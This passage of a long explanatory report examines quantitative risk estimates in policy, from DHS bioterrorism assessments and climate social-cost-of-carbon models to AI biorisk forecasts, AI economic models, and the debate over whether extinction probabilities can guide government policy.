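In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (October 2008), DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions. The 2008 edition, which was already largely finished, added indirect economic losses and environmental and agricultural damage, and corrected the formula for repeat attacks. It still reported relative risks, using an improved method that a member of the committee had helped design. DHS planned to study decision models from 2009. Parnell and colleagues thought that none of the changes in the 2008 edition would have altered the committee's findings.

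The assessments continued and multiplied. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), an audit for Congress, counted more than 20 since 2004, at a cost of at least $70 million. The auditors looked for their influence on the department's 12 plans for responding to such attacks:

| Use of the assessments | Plans |
|---|---|
| Directly informed the plan | 2 |
| Gave background, according to officials who could not document it | 7 |
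| Not used | 3 |

For two of the three plans in the last row, the officials told the auditors they had not known the assessments existed. The department did use the biological assessments to confirm that BioWatch, its programme for detecting airborne agents, could generally detect the most dangerous ones.

GAO recommended written rules on when and how officials should consult the assessments, and the department agreed. In 2016 the department put the rules on hold indefinitely because it was developing tools to estimate how much each of 102 programmes could reduce risk. The committee had asked for this help with managing risk eight years earlier, and the work was still at an early stage.

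### The assessment of gain-of-function research

The government took a more modest approach to the risk from its own research. In October 2014 it paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such experiments may make a virus more harmful or help it spread. The National Institutes of Health then hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to compare their risks with their benefits.

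Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) analyzed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. It quantified accidents most fully, as a chain of conditional steps: a virus leaves the laboratory, the outbreak escapes local control, and it spreads around the world. The analysis of misuse was only partly quantitative, and the analysis of benefits was qualitative. Separating the three avoided the main fault of the 2006 tree, because the result for accidents did not depend on guesses about what terrorists would choose.

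Gryphon mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones instead of estimating the absolute chance of a pandemic, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes. Suppose work on a modified virus is ten times as risky as work on the natural one. If the natural virus has a one in a million chance of causing a pandemic per year of research, the modified one has a one in 100,000 chance. If the first figure is one in 10,000, the second is one in 1,000. The ratio shows which experiment deserves closer scrutiny, but a funder deciding whether to allow it would also want to know which pair of figures is right.

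Policymakers used the results mainly to sort research by how much oversight it needed. In May 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board, which had overseen the study, concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional oversight. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for such proposals, and the pause ended. Reviewers had to judge case by case whether the benefits justified the risks, without a numerical limit. The nuclear regulator had made a similar choice in 1979, when it kept the Reactor Safety Study's comparisons but stopped relying on its overall risk estimate.

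### Estimates of biological risk from AI

Recent work on AI has gone back to absolute numbers. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The experts also estimated this probability if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and if such models existed alongside safeguards, including protections built into the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

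The first column of figures gives the median expert's answers. The other columns follow from those answers by arithmetic, assuming the probability stays the same every year and each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people.

| | Annual probability | Over ten years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% | 300 |
| With stronger AI | 1.5% | 14% | 1,500 |
| With stronger AI and safeguards | 0.4% | 4% | 400 |

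These figures are much more useful to an official than the 2006 chart, because they imply that the safeguards would prevent at least 1,100 expected deaths a year. The official can compare that number with the cost of the safeguards and with what the same money would achieve elsewhere. The experts also only had to answer a few broad questions, including one about the policy itself, rather than fill in thousands of branches that nobody had data for.

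This simplicity also means that nobody can check the steps. Like the 2006 assessment, the study relies on judgements about an event with almost no history, so a fivefold increase from 0.3% is hard to distinguish from a fivefold error. Most of the experts were also wrong about something easier to verify. They did not expect AI to match the virologists on that test before 2030, but a model had already done so when the institute reported its results in 2025. The 1.5% estimate may therefore describe the present risk better than the 0.3% baseline does.

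AI policy researcher Luca Righetti has built models that show the steps explicitly. His *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) starts from the results of AI capability tests and works towards expected harm by estimating how many people might attempt an attack and how likely they are to succeed with an AI model's help. Critics can dispute each factor separately. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks also allow this, but they leave out most new moves by defenders.

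Neither approach calculates what attackers would do in response to a safeguard. Some might turn to an AI model without protections, or to a DNA supplier in a country that does not require screening. The institute's experts could have allowed for this when they estimated the risk with safeguards, as the intelligence analysts could have in 2006, but their median doesn't show whether they did. If they overlooked it, 0.4% is too low for the same reason that 32 deaths was too low in the stadium example.

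## What happened to integrated assessment models in climate policy

Climate economists avoided the problem that undermined the 2006 bioterrorism tree, because carbon dioxide does not adapt to regulation as a terrorist might. They also had much better data. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the climate to a model of the economy to compare policies. For 15 years the US government used such models to estimate the cost of the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. Its published estimates ranged from $1 to several hundred dollars, and since 2025 it has had no official figure.

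### How DICE works

The economist William Nordhaus began building these models around 1990. The best known is DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy, which repeats a few steps for each period of the future:

1. Output: capital, labour and technology determine how much the world produces. People consume part of this and invest the rest.
2. Emissions: each dollar of output causes some emissions, minus whatever share people pay to avoid.
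3. Temperature: part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air and traps heat. The key number is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration doubled.
4. Damage: warming reduces output. A damage function sets the size of the loss.
5. Discounting: the model converts future gains and losses into today's values and adds them up.

The damage function in DICE gives the share of output that remains after T degrees of warming as

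L(T) = 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where the modeller chooses π₁ and π₂. With π₁ at zero and π₂ at 0.0025, for example, two degrees of warming costs about 1% of output.

DICE can search for the emissions path with the highest total welfare. It can also estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate this, the analyst runs the model twice, with slightly higher emissions in one year of the second run, and compares the damage in every later year. Suppose an extra tonne does $2 of damage next year and the damage then grows by 1% a year forever. At a discount rate *r*, the total damage is worth 2/(*r* − 0.01) today, which is $200 at 2%, $100 at 3% and $50 at 5%.

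A regulator can compare the social cost of carbon with the cost of a rule. A rule that avoids 10 million tonnes of emissions for $1 billion costs $100 a tonne, so it is worth having if the social cost of carbon is $200 a tonne but not if it is $50.

Most of the integrated assessment models behind the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, serve a different purpose from DICE. They represent parts of the economy such as power plants, vehicles and farmland in detail. Modellers usually set a target, such as keeping warming below two degrees, and use these models to find the cheapest way to meet it. This requires assumptions about technology, such as the future cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air, but it does not require a damage function, so criticism of DICE's damage function mostly does not apply to them.

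### Why the discount rate matters so much

Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so much of the harm from a tonne emitted today falls on people who are not yet born. The value today of damage D in *t* years is D/(1 + *r*)ᵗ. For $1,000 of damage in 100 years, this gives:

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | $226 |
| 2% | $138 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 5% | $7.60 |
| 7% | $1.15 |

Economists often build the discount rate from the Ramsey formula, *r* = ρ + η*g*. Here ρ measures how much less people's welfare counts merely because they live later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2% a year, someone who chooses ρ = 1% and η = 2 gets a rate of 5%. Someone who counts all generations equally (ρ = 0) and sets η at 1 gets 2%, and would pay about 18 times as much to prevent the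 same damage a century from now.

Market interest rates offer some evidence of how people trade present money for future money, but little evidence of what people owe to later generations. The German map of the climate engineering debate left that question, which is about goals, to elected decision-makers.

Uncertainty about the rate is a reason to use a lower one for the distant future. If 2% and 5% are equally likely, the mean value of the $1,000 is about $73, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.7%, below the average of 3.5%. Over 200 years the equivalent rate falls to about 2.4%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the mean.

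### The American figure from 2010 to 2026

US agencies began estimating the social cost of carbon after a federal appeals court ruled in 2008 against fuel economy standards that put no dollar value on reducing emissions. An interagency group published the first government-wide estimates in 2010, using DICE and two similar models, PAGE and FUND. Global ELR's *Social Cost of Carbon* reports that agencies used the estimates in more than 150 regulatory actions and that the group revised them three times by 2016 as new versions of the models came out.

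Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The $230 estimate comes from Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. The estimates from 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne emitted in 2030.

| Published | Whose damage counts | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, under Obama | The world's | 2.5% | $50 (2007 dollars) |
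| 2019, under Trump | The United States' | 3% | $8 (2016 dollars) |
| 2019, under Trump | The United States' | 7% | $1 (2016 dollars) |
| 2021, under Biden | The world's | 2.5% | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, under Biden | The world's | 2.5% | $140 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, under Biden | The world's | 2% | $230 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, under Biden | The world's | 1.5% | $380 (2020 dollars) |

The first Trump administration disbanded the interagency group in 2017. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) kept using similar models but counted only damage within the United States. This was the main reason the estimate for 2030 at a 3% discount rate fell from the interagency group's last figure of $50 to $8. Using a 7% rate lowered it to $1.

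Supporters of the domestic figure say American rules should be judged by their benefits to Americans. The case for the global figure depends partly on other countries doing the same. Suppose ten countries each suffer $19 of damage per tonne, and each could avoid one tonne for $50. A country that acts alone loses $31. If all ten act, each pays $50 and avoids $190 of damage. The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of the domestic figure doubt other countries would fully reciprocate.

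In 2021 the Biden administration restored the interagency estimates, adjusted for inflation. In 2023 EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* replaced the method. It followed the National Academies' advice to split the calculation into four modules (population, income and emissions; climate; damage; and discounting) so that specialists in each field could update their part. For the damage module, EPA averaged three damage functions. One estimates losses by region, another by country, and the third combines many published studies. The discount rates fall over time, for the reason given above.

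The new central estimate for a tonne emitted in 2020 was $190, at a 2% discount rate. In a presentation, EPA (2024) compared this with the earlier $51, but that figure used a 3% rate. The estimates for 2030 allow a better comparison. At a starting rate of 2.5%, the new method raised the figure from $89 to $140, or 57%. Lowering the rate to 2% raised it another 64%, to $230. So the new modules and the lower rate mattered about equally, although some of the first increase also comes from discounting, because the new method's rates decline over time.

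A separate academic estimate, $185 in Rennert, Errickson and colleagues' *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), was close to EPA's. Resources' *The Social Cost of Carbon* compares it with the $51 then in use. It only partly confirms EPA's estimate, because EPA used the same team's population and emissions projections and one of its damage functions.

President Trump disbanded the interagency group again in January 2025 and withdrew its estimates. That May, Jeffrey Clark, the White House official in charge of regulatory review, told agencies to do no more greenhouse gas analysis than the law requires (Clark, 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He wrote that agencies that had to count tonnes should still not convert them into dollars, because the uncertainties "are too great". These included the discount rate, future economic growth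 and whether people are causing climate change. Scientists do not seriously dispute that people are causing it, but economists had been arguing about the other two for decades.

EPA soon applied the new policy. Its proposal to repeal limits on power plant emissions put no value on the climate damage, Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. The research institute Resources for the Future estimated that damage to climate and health would be four to eight times the savings. EPA made the repeal final in September 2026, according to Law360's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. The Natural Resources Defense Council has sued to stop the repeal. *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, by its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin (2026), says that EPA has also proposed to find that it has no authority over power plants'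 greenhouse gases.

In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) claims more than $1.3 trillion in savings by 2055, mostly from cheaper vehicles, and lists no climate damage. If carbon dioxide has no price, no amount of extra emissions could cancel those savings. Leaving aside differences in timing, 6.8 billion extra tonnes would cancel them at $190 a tonne, while at $8 a tonne it would take about 160 billion tonnes, or roughly four years of global emissions.

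### Pindyck's critique

The economist Robert Pindyck had been making an argument similar to Clark's for years, but he drew a very different conclusion. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he argued that they also do harm by giving officials a false impression of knowledge and precision.

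Pindyck objected first to the freedom that modellers have. Nordhaus used DICE to get a social cost of carbon of $11, while Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used PAGE and recommended policies that implied a cost above $200, mainly because the two used different discount rates. Pindyck concluded that the models themselves hardly mattered, because the choice of rate determines most of the answer, and a modeller who favours strict or lax policy can pick a rate to suit.

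His second criticism was that the damage function is made up, with neither theory nor data behind it. This lack of support matters most at high temperatures. The table compares the function above with one that uses T³ instead of T². The coefficients are invented, and chosen so that both functions give the same loss at two degrees.

| Warming | Loss of output with T² | Loss of output with T³ |
|---|---|---|
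| 2 degrees | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 degrees | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 6 degrees | 8.3% | 21.3% |

Experience of small temperature changes cannot show which column is right. A Monte Carlo simulation cannot either, because it would only vary the coefficients of whichever formula the modeller had picked. Even with the formula fixed, the modeller has to choose probability distributions. Pindyck tried three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

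He thought the models therefore provided no information about the most important question, the chance of a catastrophe. At ordinary discount rates, the most likely amounts of warming do too little damage to justify strict policy, so the case for strict policy depends on that chance.

Pindyck still wanted a social cost of carbon, and he proposed asking experts directly about catastrophes. In his example, output 50 years from now falls by 10% with probability 0.2, by 30% with probability 0.1, or by 50% with probability 0.05. The expected loss is 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.5% of output. The analyst then divides the present value of avoiding such losses by the total emission cuts needed to avoid them. If the benefit is $50 trillion and the cuts are 500 billion tonnes, the social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne.

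Pindyck's method is much easier to check than DICE, but its results still depend on the discount rate. A loss in 50 years is worth more than four times as much today at a 2% rate as at 5%. Pindyck accepted this and suggested showing results for several rates. His method also depends entirely on experts' probabilities for events without precedent, as most estimates of catastrophic risk from AI do.

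### The defenders' replies

Pindyck's paper appeared alongside more favourable ones by John Weyant and by Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock. Defenders of the models generally argue that every model simplifies, and that experts who offer opinions without a formal model are still relying on one in their heads, which nobody can inspect. They also say that an agency that must weigh a rule's costs against its benefits needs some number, however rough.

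The last reply has become stronger since 2025. When EPA stopped pricing climate damage, it kept adding up compliance costs for decades ahead and left the damage out of the total. It did not adopt simpler methods or give more weight to catastrophes. It has since applied similar reasoning to other pollution. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the agency stopped putting a money value on the health effects of fine particles and ozone from new power plant turbines, because its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision". In its 2024 proposal, the agency had estimated the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million.

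By then, researchers had also answered some of Pindyck's technical criticism. The three 2023 damage functions draw on far more evidence than the one he attacked. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* called the results the best available, though the institute helped develop one of the three functions. The 57% increase at a constant starting rate suggests he was wrong to treat the choice of model as largely irrelevant.

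He was right about the limits of the data. Studies of how weather affects harvests or deaths mostly cover short periods and small changes in temperature, so they can't show what several decades of five-degree warming would do. EPA acknowledged that its estimates leave out many kinds of damage, in effect counting them as zero, and that the true cost is probably higher. It adjusted the estimates for people's aversion to risk. Its simulations also include unlikely but very costly outcomes, though only the catastrophes that its damage functions can produce.

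### What climate modellers had that AI modellers lack

The physical half of a climate model rests on measurements. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Thermometer records have covered much of the world since the 19th century, continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air go back to 1958, and ice cores preserve air from hundreds of thousands of years ago. Pindyck expected climate sensitivity to remain largely unknown for the foreseeable future. Six years later the IPCC narrowed its likely range from 1.5–4.5 degrees to 2.5–4 degrees, which is still wide but half as wide as before.

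AI researchers can measure how a system's test scores change with the computing power used to train it, but they have no comparable measurements of how those scores translate into harm. Climate economists had the same trouble with damage functions, the weakest part of their models, but in AI risk models the problem affects nearly every part.

Climate scientists also compare models systematically through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups around the world run the same experiments and publish the results in a common format. EPA could test its simple climate model against these results, and its report compares the responses of 256 climate model versions with those of seven integrated assessment models. Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop favoured using several AI risk models, warn that models with different structures would be hard to compare. Workshop participants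 also complained that AI developers have no standard template for reporting test results.

The IPCC has reviewed climate research since 1988 but does not run its own models. Its volunteer authors assess published work, respond to thousands of reviewer comments and state how confident they are in each finding. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes the summary hard for them to disown later but can weaken its wording. A full cycle takes six or seven years. A few modelling groups supply a large share of the scenarios. Mistakes get through, such as a claim in the 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035.

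The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it has far less experience than the IPCC. A seven-year assessment cycle like the IPCC's would also be too slow for AI, since SaferAI's estimates of cyber risk were due for revision after six months. The IPCC also could not protect the social cost of carbon from a change of government.

### GATE, an integrated assessment model of AI

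The research group Epoch AI built an integrated assessment model for AI. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has three linked modules that users can adjust on a website.

The first module converts investment into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If spending on chips, computing power per dollar, and algorithmic efficiency all double, effective compute rises eightfold. The planner in the model has to divide this compute between training more capable systems and running more copies of existing ones.

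The second module converts effective compute into automated work. More computing power for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, while more computing power for running AI adds "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. The third module is a standard growth model in which automation raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research, which lead to further automation.

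This feedback is the model's main result, because it can make growth accelerate. How much growth accelerates depends on the bottlenecks. Suppose output requires equal amounts of ten tasks, each done by ten of 100 workers, and AI then does nine of them almost for free. Output rises tenfold if all 100 workers can move to the tenth task, but does not rise at all if the 90 displaced workers leave the labour force, since ten people still do the tenth task. GATE allows for both extremes. It also includes limits on energy, the cost of expanding quickly, and fixed resources such as land.

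Epoch AI lists many simplifications in its model. The model leaves out shortages of training data and productivity growth from anything other than AI, and it treats progress in algorithms as a single number. Its list of tasks is fixed, although new technology usually creates new kinds of work. An optional setting allows for investors' uncertainty about how much computing power full automation would need, which is probably the most important unknown in the model.

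A bigger limitation for policymakers concerned about risk is that GATE has no equivalent of DICE's damage function. The model doesn't reduce output when criminals misuse an AI system or people lose control of one. It assumes a benevolent planner who maximizes the value of consumption over time, so it has no rival companies racing to launch. Users can add only one side effect of research, and it is positive. Society gains more from AI research than investors do, so investors put too little money into it. An official who used GATE to study a pause would therefore find its economic costs but none of its safety benefits. This omission is reasonable because Epoch AI set out to model growth and investment, but reading the result as advice on how fast to develop AI would be a mistake.

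### Models that include catastrophe

Other economists have included the danger in their analyses. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones on the trade-off between faster growth and existential risk. It also cites a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which society should adopt a powerful technology gradually, because its harms are uncertain and adopters do not bear all of them.

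A constant risk of extinction works much like a higher discount rate. At a 2% rate, $1,000 of benefit in 100 years is worth $138 today. If there is also a 1% chance of extinction each year, the probability of surviving the 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and the value falls to about $51. Greater danger can therefore make people care less about the future. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that this impatience reduces people's investment in projects that would lower the risk.

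*Strategic Preemption* models a race to build advanced AI in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor, and finds that a higher risk does not stop the race. Suppose two companies compete for a $100 billion prize, and the winning system has a 10% chance of ruining both. If one company holds back, the other launches anyway, so the first faces the same danger with no chance of the prize. Raising the risk to 30% makes the prize less valuable but still gives neither company a reason to stop alone. The result would change if one company's restraint persuaded the other to stop, or if the slower developer were safer.

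Two models from late 2026 deal with the pace of development. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes a formula for how long it takes to reach a given level of AI ability when developers cut the share of computing power they devote to research. If *t*₀ is the original time and *t* the new one,

e^(γ*t*) − 1 = M(e^(γ*t*₀) − 1),

where γ is the growth rate of research capacity and M shows how many times slower research is at the start. Suppose capacity doubles every year and developers would reach the milestone in two years. Halving the speed of research makes M equal to 2. The bracket on the right is 2² − 1 = 3, so e^(γ*t*) is 7 and *t* is 2.8 years. Research runs at half speed throughout, yet the delay is under ten months, because computing power keeps growing. A regulator who expected half the effort to take twice as long would be badly wrong.

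*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every 12. If research were halted for a year but companies could go on building data centres, there would be four times the computing power and twice the research capacity when the halt ended. This is a useful warning to negotiators, and it depends only on the assumed growth rates.

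The model also puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These are inputs taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the difference between them is not evidence that such a cap would work. *Agreements Have a Clock* states that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of risk. But from round assumptions like these it derives an "initial diffusion share" of 81.49%, and a reader who saw only that figure might well mistake it for a measurement.

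## Whether probabilities of unprecedented events can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity to justify costly policies. They warn that putting a number on a guess can make it look like a measurement.

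### The argument in premises

Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if researchers or companies make these forecasts. Their objection is to governments that act on them, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom or imposes large costs must not base this on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A probability meets that standard only if it rests on past frequencies, on a reliable theory, or on the judgement of forecasters with proven skill.
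3. No past events are similar enough to extinction from AI to supply a frequency.
4. No theory is good enough to calculate the probability.
5. Nobody can measure forecasters' skill at predicting events of this kind.

Therefore, governments should not use these probabilities to justify policies such as restricting AI development.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For extinction from AI, the choice of class determines the estimate. Scott Alexander gives two candidates in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and the predecessor died out every time, which suggests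 a risk near 100%.

Even plentiful data may not give a reliable probability for an unprecedented event. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a statistical trend fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extended it to an attack that kills everyone. This gave a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but if the trend line curved very slightly downwards, the chance would be at least 1,000 times lower.

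Theory is a better guide to the risk from asteroids than to the risk from AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can infer from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, the main unknowns are how technology will progress and how governments will respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers that takes extinction seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the risk.

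Narayanan and Kapoor support the last premise with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers.

This goes too far, because the two forecasters in their example answer different questions, and chance differences between the two sets of questions are much larger than the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Gross overestimates are even easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent dangers and none of them happens, the estimates were probably too high,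 because if they were accurate, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It is harder to find 300 dangers similar enough to extinction from AI that skill at judging them would carry over.

The argument also shows less about the size of the risk than it may seem to, because an estimate can be right even if nobody can prove it. A juror who thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, because criminal law requires stronger proof. Similarly, an official might believe the risk is 5% and accept that this belief does not justify a ban on releasing AI models.

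### How accurate the forecasters have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind and think its results support their case. The AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few participants changed their minds.

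By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability they had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
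| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts were closer on AI but further off on some other questions, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules that nothing will change or that current trends will continue. The participants' median forecasts were much more accurate than the individual ones, but did not beat the rule that trends will continue.

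The participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to their estimates for 2100, so an official cannot use their track records to choose between 0.38% and 3%. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* criticizes the plan in the tournament's report to make its forecasts more relevant to policymakers before there was good evidence that the forecasts were accurate.

A few more years of results may not help much in judging which forecasts of extinction are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another at 0.1%, both spread evenly over the years. The first would have given humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving from 2022 to 2025, and the second a chance of nearly 100%, so our survival is almost no evidence for either. The rule that nothing will change did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen,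 but it would also predict survival in the year an extinction occurred.

The errors about AI are more informative. Anyone whose low estimate for 2100 depended on slow progress should now raise it. But these questions did not test whether people could control very capable systems, the main point on which the superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith. The four results in the table are also weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, since rapid progress in language models probably explains them all.

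### How the question changes the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. They first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, they read examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". titotal quotes the median answers:

| Risk by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
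|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, which titotal attributes mainly to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one already has in mind. The examples pull people towards tiny probabilities, and percentages may pull them towards whole numbers between 1 and 100. The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which had more effect. Either way, at least one set of answers must be very far from the truth.

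Specialists also show such effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Both versions measure the same curve of probability over time, but the answers differed on every prediction question.

The format of an estimate also affects how readers react to it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", and giving a risk in more than one form helps. An official who commissions estimates could likewise ask for each one in two forms. If the two answers differ a thousandfold, neither should go into a cost-benefit analysis.

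The choice of respondents matters too. When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% when the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question. That audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Their survey also took place more than two years after the researchers' survey, had them choose a range instead of writing in a number, and added the word "unimpeded" to the question.

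Asking a larger group does not remove a bias that its members share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models' consensus is weak evidence about the risk because they learned from much the same human writing.

### Whether numbers make beliefs accountable

Words often express probabilities less clearly than numbers do. Carlsmith gave probabilities because he thought phrases such as "significant risk" made productive disagreement harder. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* adds that an expert who calls a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

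Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of confusion supports this reply. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic. But without the number, listeners would not have known how worried she was.

Numbers also make people's beliefs easier to check. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that hackers will use AI to black out the country, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict each other, since 1% of one in a thousand is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. People can also use a series of forecasts to see how opinion responds to news. On Metaculus, the combined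 forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% about two weeks before the invasion.

Consistent beliefs can still be wrong, however, and the outcome of the Ukraine forecast was known within months. Alexander also points out that a probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Someone should give a 50% chance of heads to both a fair coin and a coin biased in an unknown direction. An official who has to bet immediately can treat the two coins alike, but one who can wait should toss the second a few times first. An estimate of AI risk is therefore most useful with its supporting evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for. They largely agree with Alexander that people may assign probabilities to unique events, and object only to how governments use them.

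### Uncertainty in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor are less cautious in the essay's conclusion than in its argument, writing that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, who had worked on the MTAIR model, replied in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the blog where the essay appeared, that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the debate. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Englander agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be helpful if it is high.

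Narayanan and Kapoor can answer part of this. They discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk, and justify this by placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable view of what a government may do, but it is not evidence that the risk is low or that restrictions would backfire. Alexander calls the step from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen. Narayanan and Kapoor do not make the mistake as plainly as Cowen did, but their remarks on restrictions come close.

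Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, raised a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on a number. An official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, but most estimates already include some guess about how people will respond. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the estimated risk would be low, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission for that reason. Climate economists can describe a world without climate policy, but AI development without safety work is harder to describe because companies need controllable systems in order to sell them. Sharpe concluded that probabilities are useless here. But forecasters can give separate estimates with and without a policy, as the biosecurity experts did for safeguards on AI models, although such estimates are no easier to verify.

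### Refusing to estimate is also a choice

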